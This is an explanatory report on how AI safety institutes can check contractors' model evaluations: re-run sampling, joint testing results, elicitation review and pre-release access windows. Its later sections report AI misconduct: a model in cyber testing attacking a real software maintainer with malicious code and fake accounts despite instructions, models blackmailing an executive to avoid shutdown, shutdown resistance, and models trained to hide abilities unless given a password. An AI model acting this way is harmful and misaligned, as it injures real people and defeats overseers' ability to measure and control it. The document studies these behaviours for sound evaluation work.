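An institute needs fewer runs to find faulty items than to compare scores precisely. If 5% of a large test's items are faulty, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one. In a test of only 200 items, ten of them faulty, the chance is 97%. The 40 tasks in the earlier example would have a 90% chance of including at least one.

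Including a faulty item is not the same as noticing the fault, so someone also has to read the transcripts of the repeated runs.

The institute can draw conclusions about the whole test if it chooses items at random, but it will find more faults for the same money if it chooses the riskiest ones. Good candidates are the kinds of run that Dubois and colleagues suggest reading to find faults, such as very short successes, and any hard tasks on which the report's main claim depends.

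Suppose ten of the 200 tasks are faulty, and six of those are among 30 that look risky. A random sample of 60 tasks would include three faulty ones on average. A sample of all 30 risky tasks and a random 30 of the others would include six or seven. An institute that treated this second sample as random would conclude that about 11% of the test was faulty, rather than 5%. It should therefore report the two groups separately, and use only the random group to estimate how many faults remain among the tasks it did not check.

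Selecting items by their results also biases the comparison. If a reviewer repeats only tasks that the contractor's model solved, the score will almost always fall, even if nobody has made a mistake, because some of those successes were lucky. For example, if the model has a 60% chance of solving each task, the contractor's score on the selected tasks would be 100% and the institute's would be about 60%. Repeating only failures has the opposite effect. To avoid this bias, the institute can choose items by features that don't depend on whether the model passed, or run each selected item several more times under both sets of conditions it wants to compare.

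The contractor should not know in advance which items the institute will repeat. A dishonest contractor could run those items many times and submit the best results, or invent results only for the others. An honest one might still take more care over the items it expects someone to check, so they would no longer represent the rest. The institute can prevent both by choosing the items after the contractor has delivered all the logs, or at least their hashes. It should use a random number generator for the random part of the selection and record the generator's starting value, so it can later show that nobody picked convenient items.

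### The first joint test, November 2024

No institute has published a spot re-run of a contractor's evaluation, but institutes have compared their own results with one another. They first did so in October and November 2024, when the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B as a trial of joint testing. They used public benchmarks that were already too easy for the best models, because they wanted to learn about methods rather than the model.

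On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams even used the same eight examples. Their scores still differed by more than five percentage points.

The teams, whose technical staff met every week, shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the differences came from output parsing and token limits. Output parsing is how the code finds the final answer in the model's text, so a parser written for a different format can mark a correct answer as wrong. A token limit can cut the model off before it reaches its answer. Once the teams had aligned their methods, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%. The American score was 96.4% and the British one 94.8%.

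The correction removed more than 60% of the errors in Singapore's original result. The margins given for the American and British scores were only about half a point, so an outsider might have taken any of the original scores as precise. Such margins account for chance but not for differences in method. Comparing the results showed that something was wrong, and the shared code and logs made it possible to find the cause. An institute whose result differs from a contractor's would need the same materials to explain the difference.

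The institutes also tested reading comprehension with SQuAD2.0, which includes questions that have no answer in the text. They deliberately wrote their prompts differently:

| Institute | Prompt | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| US | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions | 82.7 |
| Singapore | Four examples, basic instructions | 77.5 |
| UK | No examples, basic instructions | 73.3 |

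In this case no code needed correcting, because each score was a fair measure of the model with the prompt used. The institutes discussed reporting the spread of scores across prompts, as well as registering methods before testing so that such choices would be clear. A contractor and an institute that haven't agreed on a prompt could differ by nine points even if neither made an error.

### Repeating agent tests

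Baek and colleagues (2026) have come closest so far to an independent reproduction of an agent test. In their study, the Singaporean and South Korean institutes together wrote 12 scenarios in which an agent must do routine office work, such as scheduling a meeting or processing a refund, without disclosing private information. Both institutes tested the same three models ten times on each scenario, using the same LLM judge and marking criteria. But each built its own software. Singapore used an in-house system and Korea used one based on Inspect, and they connected the tools and the simulated user in different ways.

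The figures below are the shares of runs in which the agent met every criterion for both doing the task and protecting the data.

| Scenarios | Model | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea's six | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Five of the six pairs are within five points of each other. The exception is Model B on Singapore's scenarios, where it succeeded in 35 of 60 runs in Singapore and 21 of 60 in Korea. For six scenarios with ten runs each, the widest 95% band is about ±18 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 23-point gap. The model protected the data almost perfectly in both countries but completed the task correctly less often in Korea. Baek and colleagues don't identify the cause. They conclude that results are hard to reproduce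 with independently built software, even after attempts to align the two environments.

Unfinished runs also affected the comparison. Singapore left out 17 of its runs of Korea's scenarios that had hit a limit, while Korea had no such runs. If Singapore had counted them as failures, Model A's score on those scenarios would have been 20.0%, the same as in Korea. A contractor and an institute should agree on how to treat unfinished runs before they compare results.

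The shared judge and criteria limit what this agreement can prove, because any mistake in them would affect both countries' scores. People checked a 10% sample and agreed with the judge on 99.3% of criteria for Singapore's runs and 95.6% for Korea's, so large errors of this kind are unlikely.

Nine members of the International Network took part in the third joint exercise, which examined how the settings of agent tests affect their results. UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models on Intercode and Cybench. They first ran the same baseline to check that their set-ups matched, then changed one setting at a time.

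The uncertainty in the success rates fell over the first five runs per item and then levelled off, probably because extra runs average out the variation between runs of the same item but not the variation between items. Five runs per item is therefore a reasonable starting point. An institute comparing its results with a contractor's on identical items may still benefit from more, because the comparison cancels out the variation between items and further runs continue to reduce its uncertainty.

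The report's detailed results show that Model E's success rate fell at higher temperatures while Model F's hardly changed, although its closing recommendations swap the two models. In a separate test by Korea, temperature made no significant difference to a third model. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a small difference in temperature is harmless just because it was harmless for another model.

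Seah and colleagues also found faults that a repeat could easily miss. One task's instructions referred to a file called "encrypt.txt" that was really named "encrypt.py". This directly caused only four of ten attempts to fail, so a reviewer who repeated the task once might have seen nothing wrong. Repeating another task would only have reproduced the failure, because both models failed all ten attempts. In at least one of those, the agent couldn't download a file from the internet that a person could open in an ordinary browser.

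The report suggests using pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts, when a single success is enough. This is often the right measure for a dangerous ability, but the contractor and the institute both have to use it. A model with a 30% chance of solving a task in one run has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten. If the contractor reports pass@10 and the institute makes one run per task, their results could appear to disagree badly even if the model behaved identically for both.

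A separate part of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, used a single run for each model and language. One model acted safely on 57.1% of 156 tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi. Chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 11 points in the worst case, so these results don't establish that the model was less safe in Farsi. For this reason, Seah and colleagues relied more on patterns of behaviour than on exact figures.

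### Rare behaviour

A model may do something serious in only a few runs, so a small repeat can easily miss it. During UK AISI's cyber testing in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 acted outside the limits of its task and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs out of 43. If that was the true rate, five repeat runs would have a 31% chance of missing the behaviour, and an institute would need 13 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

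The most serious conduct was rarer still. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes a case in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. If the true rate of such attacks was one run in 43, there would be a 36% chance of seeing none in another 43 runs. When a contractor's log shows a rare but dangerous act, an institute should not dismiss it because a repeat run looked normal.

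### Changing one condition at a time

An ordinary repeat keeps every condition the same to see whether a result recurs. An institute can also change only one condition to find out what caused the result.

UK AISI did this to investigate the July incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the model, without internet access, from a summary of its work just before the attack. They added to the summary more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four additions, the model usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and outside the task's limits. But even with 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run they observed. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

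The result rules out the simple explanation that the model in the incident attacked only because it lacked evidence that its target was real. It also shows that asking a model what it would do is no substitute for running it. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would harm real people.

Replays may be less reliable when the model recognises that it is in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't attack, but this may be partly because it suspected it was being tested. Similarly, if the institute repeats a contractor's agent test with simulated services in place of live ones, the change may alter the model's behaviour.

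Prism, a research tool built on Inspect and the coding agent Claude Code, automates experiments of this kind. One AI agent proposes an explanation for a model's behaviour, and others design the changes, run the tests and analyse the transcripts. The analysing agent isn't told the expected result or which group received which change. Prism can also add a placebo group, in which a neutral sentence of similar length replaces the one under study. This helps researchers tell whether an effect comes from removing that particular sentence or from shortening the prompt.

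In one investigation, Prism examined Agentic Misalignment, a published test that measures how often a model resorts to blackmail. The model works as a company's email assistant, discovers that an executive is about to shut it down, and finds evidence that the executive is having an affair. The test's scorer flagged all 72 runs in which GPT-4.1 put pressure on the executive directly, but none of the 39 in which the model worked only through someone else, for example by urging a colleague to use the affair against the executive.

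This flaw could make a change look safer than it was. When the prompt told GPT-4.1 that someone was monitoring its private notes, the share of runs in which it directly used the secret against the executive fell from 81% to 55%. An evaluator who relied on the original scorer would have seen this as a large improvement. But the share of runs with any kind of blackmail fell only from 94% to 86%, a drop that chance could explain.

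Prism also produced a false alarm. In an early experiment, removing one instruction seemed to reduce another model's resistance to shutdown from 88% of runs to 55%. With 60 runs per group and a more reliable LLM judge, the figures were 78% and 75%. Automated experiments can test many possible causes with little effort, but the more they test, the more often an apparent effect will arise by chance. An institute should repeat any surprising finding on new runs before raising it with a contractor.

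The same approach would show how much the exposed file mattered in the hypothetical cyber test. The institute could run the 14 affected tasks five times with the file and five times without it, after checking that the file had been removed. Because both conditions would use new runs, lucky successes in the contractor's original log would not distort the comparison. With 14 tasks, chance could produce a gap of up to about 17 percentage points, so a larger drop without the file would be good evidence that the model had relied on it.

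## Elicitation review: was the model tested at its full ability?

A result can pass every check described so far and still understate what a model can do. Suppose the cyber test had none of the faults described earlier, so the 60% score was valid. The model might still have solved 70% of the tasks if the contractor hadn't stopped every run after 100 steps.

### Whose best effort the score should reflect

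The 60% applies to one set-up and is only weak evidence that a capable attacker could not get more out of the model. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* lists under-elicitation among the limitations of pass rates, the main figures UK AISI reports from its pre-release tests.

Governments need the stronger claim when they assess misuse, because attackers can rewrite prompts, add tools and pay for longer runs. METR (2024) adds, in its example guidelines for elicitation, that a thief or an insider could fine-tune a model (train it further), and that the many users of a widely released model will try many approaches. A claim about one set-up is enough for a company that plans to use exactly that set-up.

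The stronger claim also has to specify the attacker. According to UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, malicious actors differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their computing resources. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers' safety policies partly on whether the developers' elicitation matches the efforts of potential attackers. In one policy, the developer promised to take account of the resources available to the relevant actors. The policy scored 75% on this point, with a request for more detail on those resources.

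An institute can avoid this vagueness by describing the attacker in the contract, for example as two experienced programmers with $10,000 to spend on computing. The contractor then knows how much elicitation to do, and a reviewer can judge whether 100 steps was a reasonable limit.

### Guidance from UK AISI and the International Network

UK AISI's protocol, published in July 2025, is a checklist that it wrote to standardise elicitation across its own research teams. It has three aims:

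- Scientific rigour: researchers should set a suitable baseline, decide what type of analysis they are doing, run a pilot study and prevent test data from leaking into development.
- Sharing knowledge: they should report results in a consistent format, including methods that didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat them.
- Craftsmanship: they should find and fix egregious failures, check that the model has and uses suitable tools, and exhaust the prompting techniques that might help, such as asking it to reason step by step.

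UK AISI treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as evolving norms. A reviewer could confirm from records that a contractor ran a pilot study, but would need experience to judge whether the contractor had tried all the useful prompts.

The International Network's 2026 rules are easier to check. The Network advises evaluators to divide the items into three sets with no overlap: two to five items for exploring the model's behaviour by hand, 70–80% for adjusting prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. Evaluators should also record every setting they tried, which ones they discarded and why they chose the final configuration.

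The 200 cyber tasks might be split into sets of 4, 146 and 50, with the final score based on the set of 50. If the model solved 60% of those 50 tasks in single runs, the margin of error would be about ±14 percentage points. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the number of items in the exploratory and tuning sets usually matters more than their share of the total. An institute could instead pay the contractor to write 40 extra tasks for tuning and keep all 200 for the final score.

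Similar tasks should go in the same set, either tuning or final. *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (2026), which tests ways of improving scaffolds automatically, used different databases for the tuning and final tasks in one of its experiments. In the cyber test, tasks that share a simulated network should stay together, or the contractor could learn about the final tasks while tuning.

### How tuning can inflate a score

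The Network describes tuning on the tasks used for the final result as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. This tuning can inflate a score even if none of the changes helps. Suppose the contractor tries ten prompts on the same 50 tasks, and each prompt gives the model a 60% chance of solving any task. The best of the ten will score about 71% on average, by luck. On 50 new tasks, the same prompt would score about 60%.

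Tuning can also produce prompts that work only on the tasks the contractor has seen. If half of the tuning tasks have a password in a configuration file, an instruction to look there first will raise the score on those tasks but may not help on others.

A separate final set can reveal both problems if it is large enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes tuning an agent on 81 test cases and holding back another 19. The score rose by 11.1 points on the tuning cases and 10.5 on the held-back cases, which suggests that the improvement was real. The study's other held-out sets had only four to eight cases, so a single case was worth 12 to 25 points and the scores could show little except gross failure. *VeRO* (2026), a study of agents that improve other agents, did not split its 137 items three ways, for much the same reason.

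Evaluators can also misuse a final set by looking at it more than once. *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* tested several candidates on held-out items before choosing between them, and says readers should treat some of its results as the best of three. A reviewer should therefore use the labelled logs and the gateway's records to count how many times the contractor ran the final set.

A contractor can also overstate what an attacker could achieve if it gives the model help that the attacker wouldn't have. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit answers repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the extra submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 points when the model got feedback on whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it didn't. Someone with a hard scientific question usually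 has no answer key to provide that feedback, but an attacker breaking into a computer can often see whether the attempt worked, so such feedback is more realistic in a cyber test.

### How much larger budgets help

Better elicitation can improve a model's performance as much as a large increase in training compute. UK AISI's protocol cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as five to 20 times more training compute would have, but it doesn't name the models. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues attribute a higher range, 10 to 100 times for some techniques, to a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues. That study predates today's models and agents, so it's a poor guide to how much a contractor might be missing now.

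UK AISI's more recent *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* covers the effect of larger token budgets. UK AISI and the security company Irregular tested models released before and during November 2025 on their private cyber tasks. The newer models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled, so each further gain took twice as many additional tokens as the last.

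McFadyen and colleagues at UK AISI ran tests in other subjects. They ran Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 on five benchmarks, with five runs per item under each feedback condition. The table compares the usual published budget, or the top of its range, with the largest budget they tried.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget, in tokens | Average gain, in points |
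|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Evaluators already use large budgets on the software benchmarks, so the small gains there don't show that budgets are unimportant. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on those two benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. UK AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when a model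 can check its own work, for example by running code.

The token budget can also change a headline estimate of risk. UK AISI calculates time horizons for cyber tasks at an 80% success rate, while METR usually uses 50%. For the most advanced models in UK AISI's analysis, which covered releases up to April 2026, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones, so a budget that was adequate for last year's model may be too small for a newer one.

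Better elicitation can't raise a score that is already near the top. UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on its longest narrow cyber tasks, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. It would need harder tasks to find those models' limits.

### How much the scaffold matters

Experiments with scaffolds have produced less consistent results. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) used Inspect to compare three scaffolds on GAIA, a test of general tasks such as searching the web and reading files. One was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The other two made the model plan first, and one of these also had it rate its own progress. The models were three versions of Claude (Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5.

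On GAIA's harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 points and GPT-5.5's by 6. The results did not support Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. The 28-point figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and it falls to 14 if those runs are counted as failures. ReAct also had different tools from the other scaffolds, so planning may not explain the whole difference.

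METR found no clear gain from using Claude Code with Opus 4.5, or Codex with GPT-5, instead of its own general scaffolds. When METR repeatedly resampled its data, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex did so in 14.5%. This is evidence against the online criticism that METR underrated models by not using those products, although it covers only two models. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* also found that changing the scaffold made a fairly small difference to the same model's success rate, of up to eight points, even though some scaffolds used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task.

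The benchmark may explain some of the disagreement. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different scaffolds agreed when ranking the same models, with higher scores meaning closer agreement. The score was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, though the Mind2Web estimate was very uncertain.

Small experiments can also exaggerate the effect. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o with four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks. One model's score differed by up to 27 points between scaffolds, a gap of only four tasks. Repeating one combination of model and scaffold changed the result on two tasks, so chance could account for much of the gap.

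A contractor that makes a claim about a model's limits should test the model with at least two scaffolds, since nobody can predict which one will suit a new model and test. Gundlach and colleagues recommend running several and taking the best when the aim is to measure maximum ability. The contractor should choose the best scaffold on the tuning items, because choosing it on the final test items would inflate the score.

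### Reviewing the contractor's elicitation

UK AISI's protocol and the Network's rules are instructions for people doing elicitation, so an institute would have to adapt them to check someone else's work. It can start with the settings in the log, which for the cyber test are the step and token limits, the model's reasoning effort, the tools in the sandbox and the number of submissions allowed. The reviewer would also look for a record of the alternatives the contractor tried. If there is none, the contractor may have used the first set-up that worked.

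Evaluators need to decide separately whether to test the model with its safeguards on, and the Network asks them to state and justify their choice. Testing with safeguards on measures what an ordinary user of the product might obtain, while testing with them off measures what the model could do for someone who had bypassed or removed them.

The log can also show whether the budget was too small, without any new runs. Suppose the model solved 108 tasks within 50 steps and 120 within 100. Doubling the limit added 12 tasks, or six points. If each further doubling also added six points, 300 steps would add about 9.5 points and bring the score to roughly 70%. McFadyen and colleagues use a similar test, treating a curve as nearly flat if the gain from the last doubling of the budget is equivalent to less than one point per tenfold increase. The contractor's gain is equivalent to about 20 points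 per tenfold increase.

A flat curve would be weaker evidence than a rising one. McFadyen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview both levelled off on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network. Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the attack. A curve can also flatten because the scaffold handles long runs badly.

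Next, the reviewer reads the failed runs for causes that someone could fix. METR's guidelines sort failures into three types:

| Type | Example | METR's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses, a tool breaks, or a mistaken limit ends the run | Fix the cause and rerun the task, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical point | Try to improve this on the tuning tasks, then accept the failures that remain |
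| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix it as if it were spurious, or treat it as real after trying to fix it on the tuning tasks |

An institute should rerun spurious failures, such as refusals, rather than count them as successes, because a model that stops refusing may still be unable to do the task. METR also says that evaluators' decisions to exclude or repeat runs shouldn't lower the total score, because a drop could be a sign that someone is trying to make the model look weak. METR published these guidelines in March 2024, before it had run a full evaluation this way, and described them as informed guesses.

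The reviewer can then compare the contractor's results with the developer's. The developer won't have a score for a private cyber test, but it may have published one for a public benchmark such as Cybench. If the model scores far below the developer's Cybench result when run with the contractor's scaffold, the scaffold or the hosting may be the cause. A similar score is only mildly reassuring, because a scaffold that works on short public challenges may fail on long private ones.

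### A challenge by a second team

METR's guidelines ask evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and suggest that another team should ideally test this declaration by trying. An institute could apply the same idea to the cyber test, with its own staff or another contractor as the second team:

1. Choose 40 of the 200 tasks at random for the second team to work on, and another 50 that it may not see.
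2. Give two people five working days, the contractor's code and the logs for the 40 tasks. They may change the prompts, tools, scaffold and limits, but not the tasks or the scorer.
3. Freeze the team's set-up at the end of the fifth day.
4. Run the contractor's set-up and the new one on the 50 hidden tasks, five times each.

The last step takes 500 runs, five per task for each of the two set-ups on 50 tasks. UK AISI's cyber runs cost about $10 on average with a limit of 50 million tokens, so at that price the comparison would cost about $5,000, plus the team's time and experiments. Rerunning the contractor's set-up is worth the money because it shows what the model scores on these tasks under current conditions. With five runs per task, run-to-run variation could produce a gap of up to about nine points between the two set-ups.

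Suppose the contractor's set-up succeeds in 150 of its 250 runs (60%) and the second team's in 175 (70%). The ten-point gain is just outside the range expected from chance, and the institute can look for its cause in the transcripts. If most of the new successes came after step 100, the contractor's 100-step limit probably caused the lower score. The institute should then run the other tasks with the higher limit and withdraw any claim that the model could solve only 60%.

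The new score is still not a maximum, since a third team might do better. How the team raised the score also affects which attackers could do the same. Anyone can raise a step limit, so almost every attacker could get this improvement. If the team had built a complex scaffold that only experts could write, the higher score might apply only to well-resourced groups.

If the second team's set-up succeeds in 152 runs instead, its score is 60.8% and the true gain probably lies between about −8 and +10 points. The institute could report that it found no improvement, but it couldn't rule out that one was possible. Testing all 160 tasks that the team hadn't worked on would narrow the range to about ±5 points.

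The average can also hide an important success. If the model solves one very hard task it had always failed, the score barely changes, but the contractor can no longer say the task is beyond the model. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach if at least two of its five runs succeed, which reduces the risk of counting a lucky guess. An institute could report the number of newly reachable tasks alongside the change in the average.

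When a second team finds no improvement, the result means more if the institute checks that the team didn't fail for a trivial reason. For example, when METR compared scaffolds, it read transcripts of tasks on which Claude Code or Codex had done much worse than its own scaffolds, and found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. After re-scoring those runs, METR was still concerned that Claude Code needed more tokens, so it raised Opus 4.5's token budget from 8 million to 32 million, but the preliminary result barely changed.

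An institute could also test the second team by giving it a copy of the evaluation with a known weakness, such as a prompt that cuts off half the instructions. If the team doesn't find the weakness within five days, its failure to improve the contractor's set-up is only weak evidence that the set-up was good.

### What a review can say about a model's limits

Critics can object that no review can prove a model was tested at its full ability. Someone may invent a better elicitation method later, and far more people will use the model after release than search for such methods before it. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* questions whether even fine-tuning on examples of human work would reveal everything a model can do. The model might do better with strategies that no human would use, or need far more examples than the evaluators have.

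The model may also hold back during a test. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues studied this in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), using language models they had trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Better prompting recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions. On a coding task, only fine-tuning recovered it from models trained with the researchers' new, more resistant hiding method. The researchers recommend fine-tuning where possible, but a contractor can fine-tune a private model only if the developer allows it.

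Evaluators usually limit their claim to a stated amount of effort, so that they don't have to prove they found the model's maximum ability. An institute might report that two experienced people spent five days on the test with safeguards off and a limit of 50 million tokens per run, and that their best set-up scored 60.8% on tasks they hadn't seen. Attackers have limited time and money too, so an official can compare the team's effort with what a particular kind of attacker could put in. UK AISI has been similarly cautious about independent evaluations in general, and considers the science too immature to certify that a system is safe.

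This reply works better against the first objection than the second. If the model failed because it lacked the skill, an attacker would probably need more effort or a better method than the second team's. But if the model was holding back, an attacker who knew what triggered the hidden ability might need almost no effort. An institute that suspects the model held back should say that its estimate assumes the model was trying, and ask the developer for access to fine-tune the model.

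A claim based on stated effort also needs a date, because falling prices will make a budget of 50 million tokens affordable to more people, and a public scaffold may soon outperform the one the second team built in five days. If officials still rely on the result after such a change, the institute should repeat the challenge with the new scaffold or a larger budget.

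## How much review fits before a model is released

The second team's elicitation challenge takes five working days, and its 500 comparison runs come after that. UK AISI had only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it. An institute that relies on a contractor also has to fit both the contractor's test and the later check of its result into the pre-deployment window.

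### Documented testing periods

Developers sometimes state in a system card, which describes a model's testing, how long outsiders had access to the model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects these statements and similar ones from evaluators' own reports. Claude did much of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so the list may contain mistakes. The entries below are those for 2025 and 2026 that give a length of time for METR, SecureBio or an institute.

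| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier version |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of testing, starting four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week |
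| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| | | CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| | | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The institutes all had short access periods. Even UK AISI's eight days with Opus 4.5 included only six working days, because they began on a Thursday. Developers don't always disclose these periods, so they may have been longer or shorter for other models. Early access doesn't always lead to early results. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before release and shared preliminary results three weeks later.

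The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a much higher standard of at least 20 business days for most serious risks and testing methods. METR's access to GPT-5 is the only case in the table that comes close.

UK AISI also planned for more time than it later got. In October 2024, its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described three tiers of testing. Automated tests would take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality assurance and reporting. Tests with manual elicitation and some expert probing would take one to two weeks, and the deepest assessments several weeks. Checking and reporting could therefore take longer than the automated tests, even when UK AISI did all the work.

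### What else uses up the window

Developers often change the model during testing. SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 over eight days. Apollo Research received one version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January and another on 26 January, ten days before release. Apollo expected to need a significant amount of time to develop its experiments and decided not to give a formal assessment. If a new version arrives during a contractor's test, the contractor can repeat a small set of tasks on it and start again only if the results differ by more than chance would explain.

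Developers may also limit how many requests an evaluator can make at once. Suppose the contractor runs each of its 200 cyber tasks five times, and each run takes two hours on average. The test takes 40 hours with 50 runs at a time, but 200 hours with 10, which is more than eight days of continuous running.

A contractor may not get the same access as the institute. As a trusted testing partner, UK AISI can get developers to switch off their cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. If a contractor has only ordinary access, its score will partly measure the filters. Evaluators outside government can get more than ordinary access. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, and let it see the model's unedited reasoning.

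Such access comes with conditions. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its published text. An institute may likewise need the developer's consent before a contractor can use an unreleased model or see its transcripts, and the contractor's staff may need security clearance. Institutes and developers have published little about how long these approvals take. An institute should arrange them when it signs the contract, since a contractor with a one-week window can do little if permission arrives on the fourth day.

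### Access rules in late 2026

UK AISI cannot require developers to provide a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that the institute depends on developers' goodwill and that only legislation could change this. The American system is also voluntary.

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 under which developers can give the US government early access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days. Summaries differ on when this period ends. According to Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026), it ends before the broader release. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, it ends before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners. If A&O Shearman is right and a foreign institute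 counts as a trusted partner, that institute might not get access until the US government's period ends.

The order also affects who can do the testing. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency must develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and setting the threshold at which a model is covered. NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026) quotes conditions on access, including confidentiality, cybersecurity and protection against insider risk. A contractor who handles a covered model would probably have to meet similar conditions.

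The administration completed its voluntary framework for cyber testing by the August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). But the White House had not published it as of 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without the text, outsiders could not tell what role contractors had or how anyone would check their work.

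Later that month, American testing reportedly delayed British testing. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relays a Politico report that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. The report followed the release of Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, and that "they're American companies".

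The administration then reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Writing in mid-November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is longer than most of the windows in the table. They warned that UK AISI could no longer count on early access. An institute in this position should pay contractors to prepare their tests in advance, and agree with them what to do if the model arrives only on release day.

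### UK AISI's pause and its effect on repeat runs

An institute can also lose testing time through its own mistakes. The July incident with Mythos 5 happened in tests that UK AISI ran with internet access on and the developers' cyber classifiers off, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). UK AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of a security alert on 28 July.

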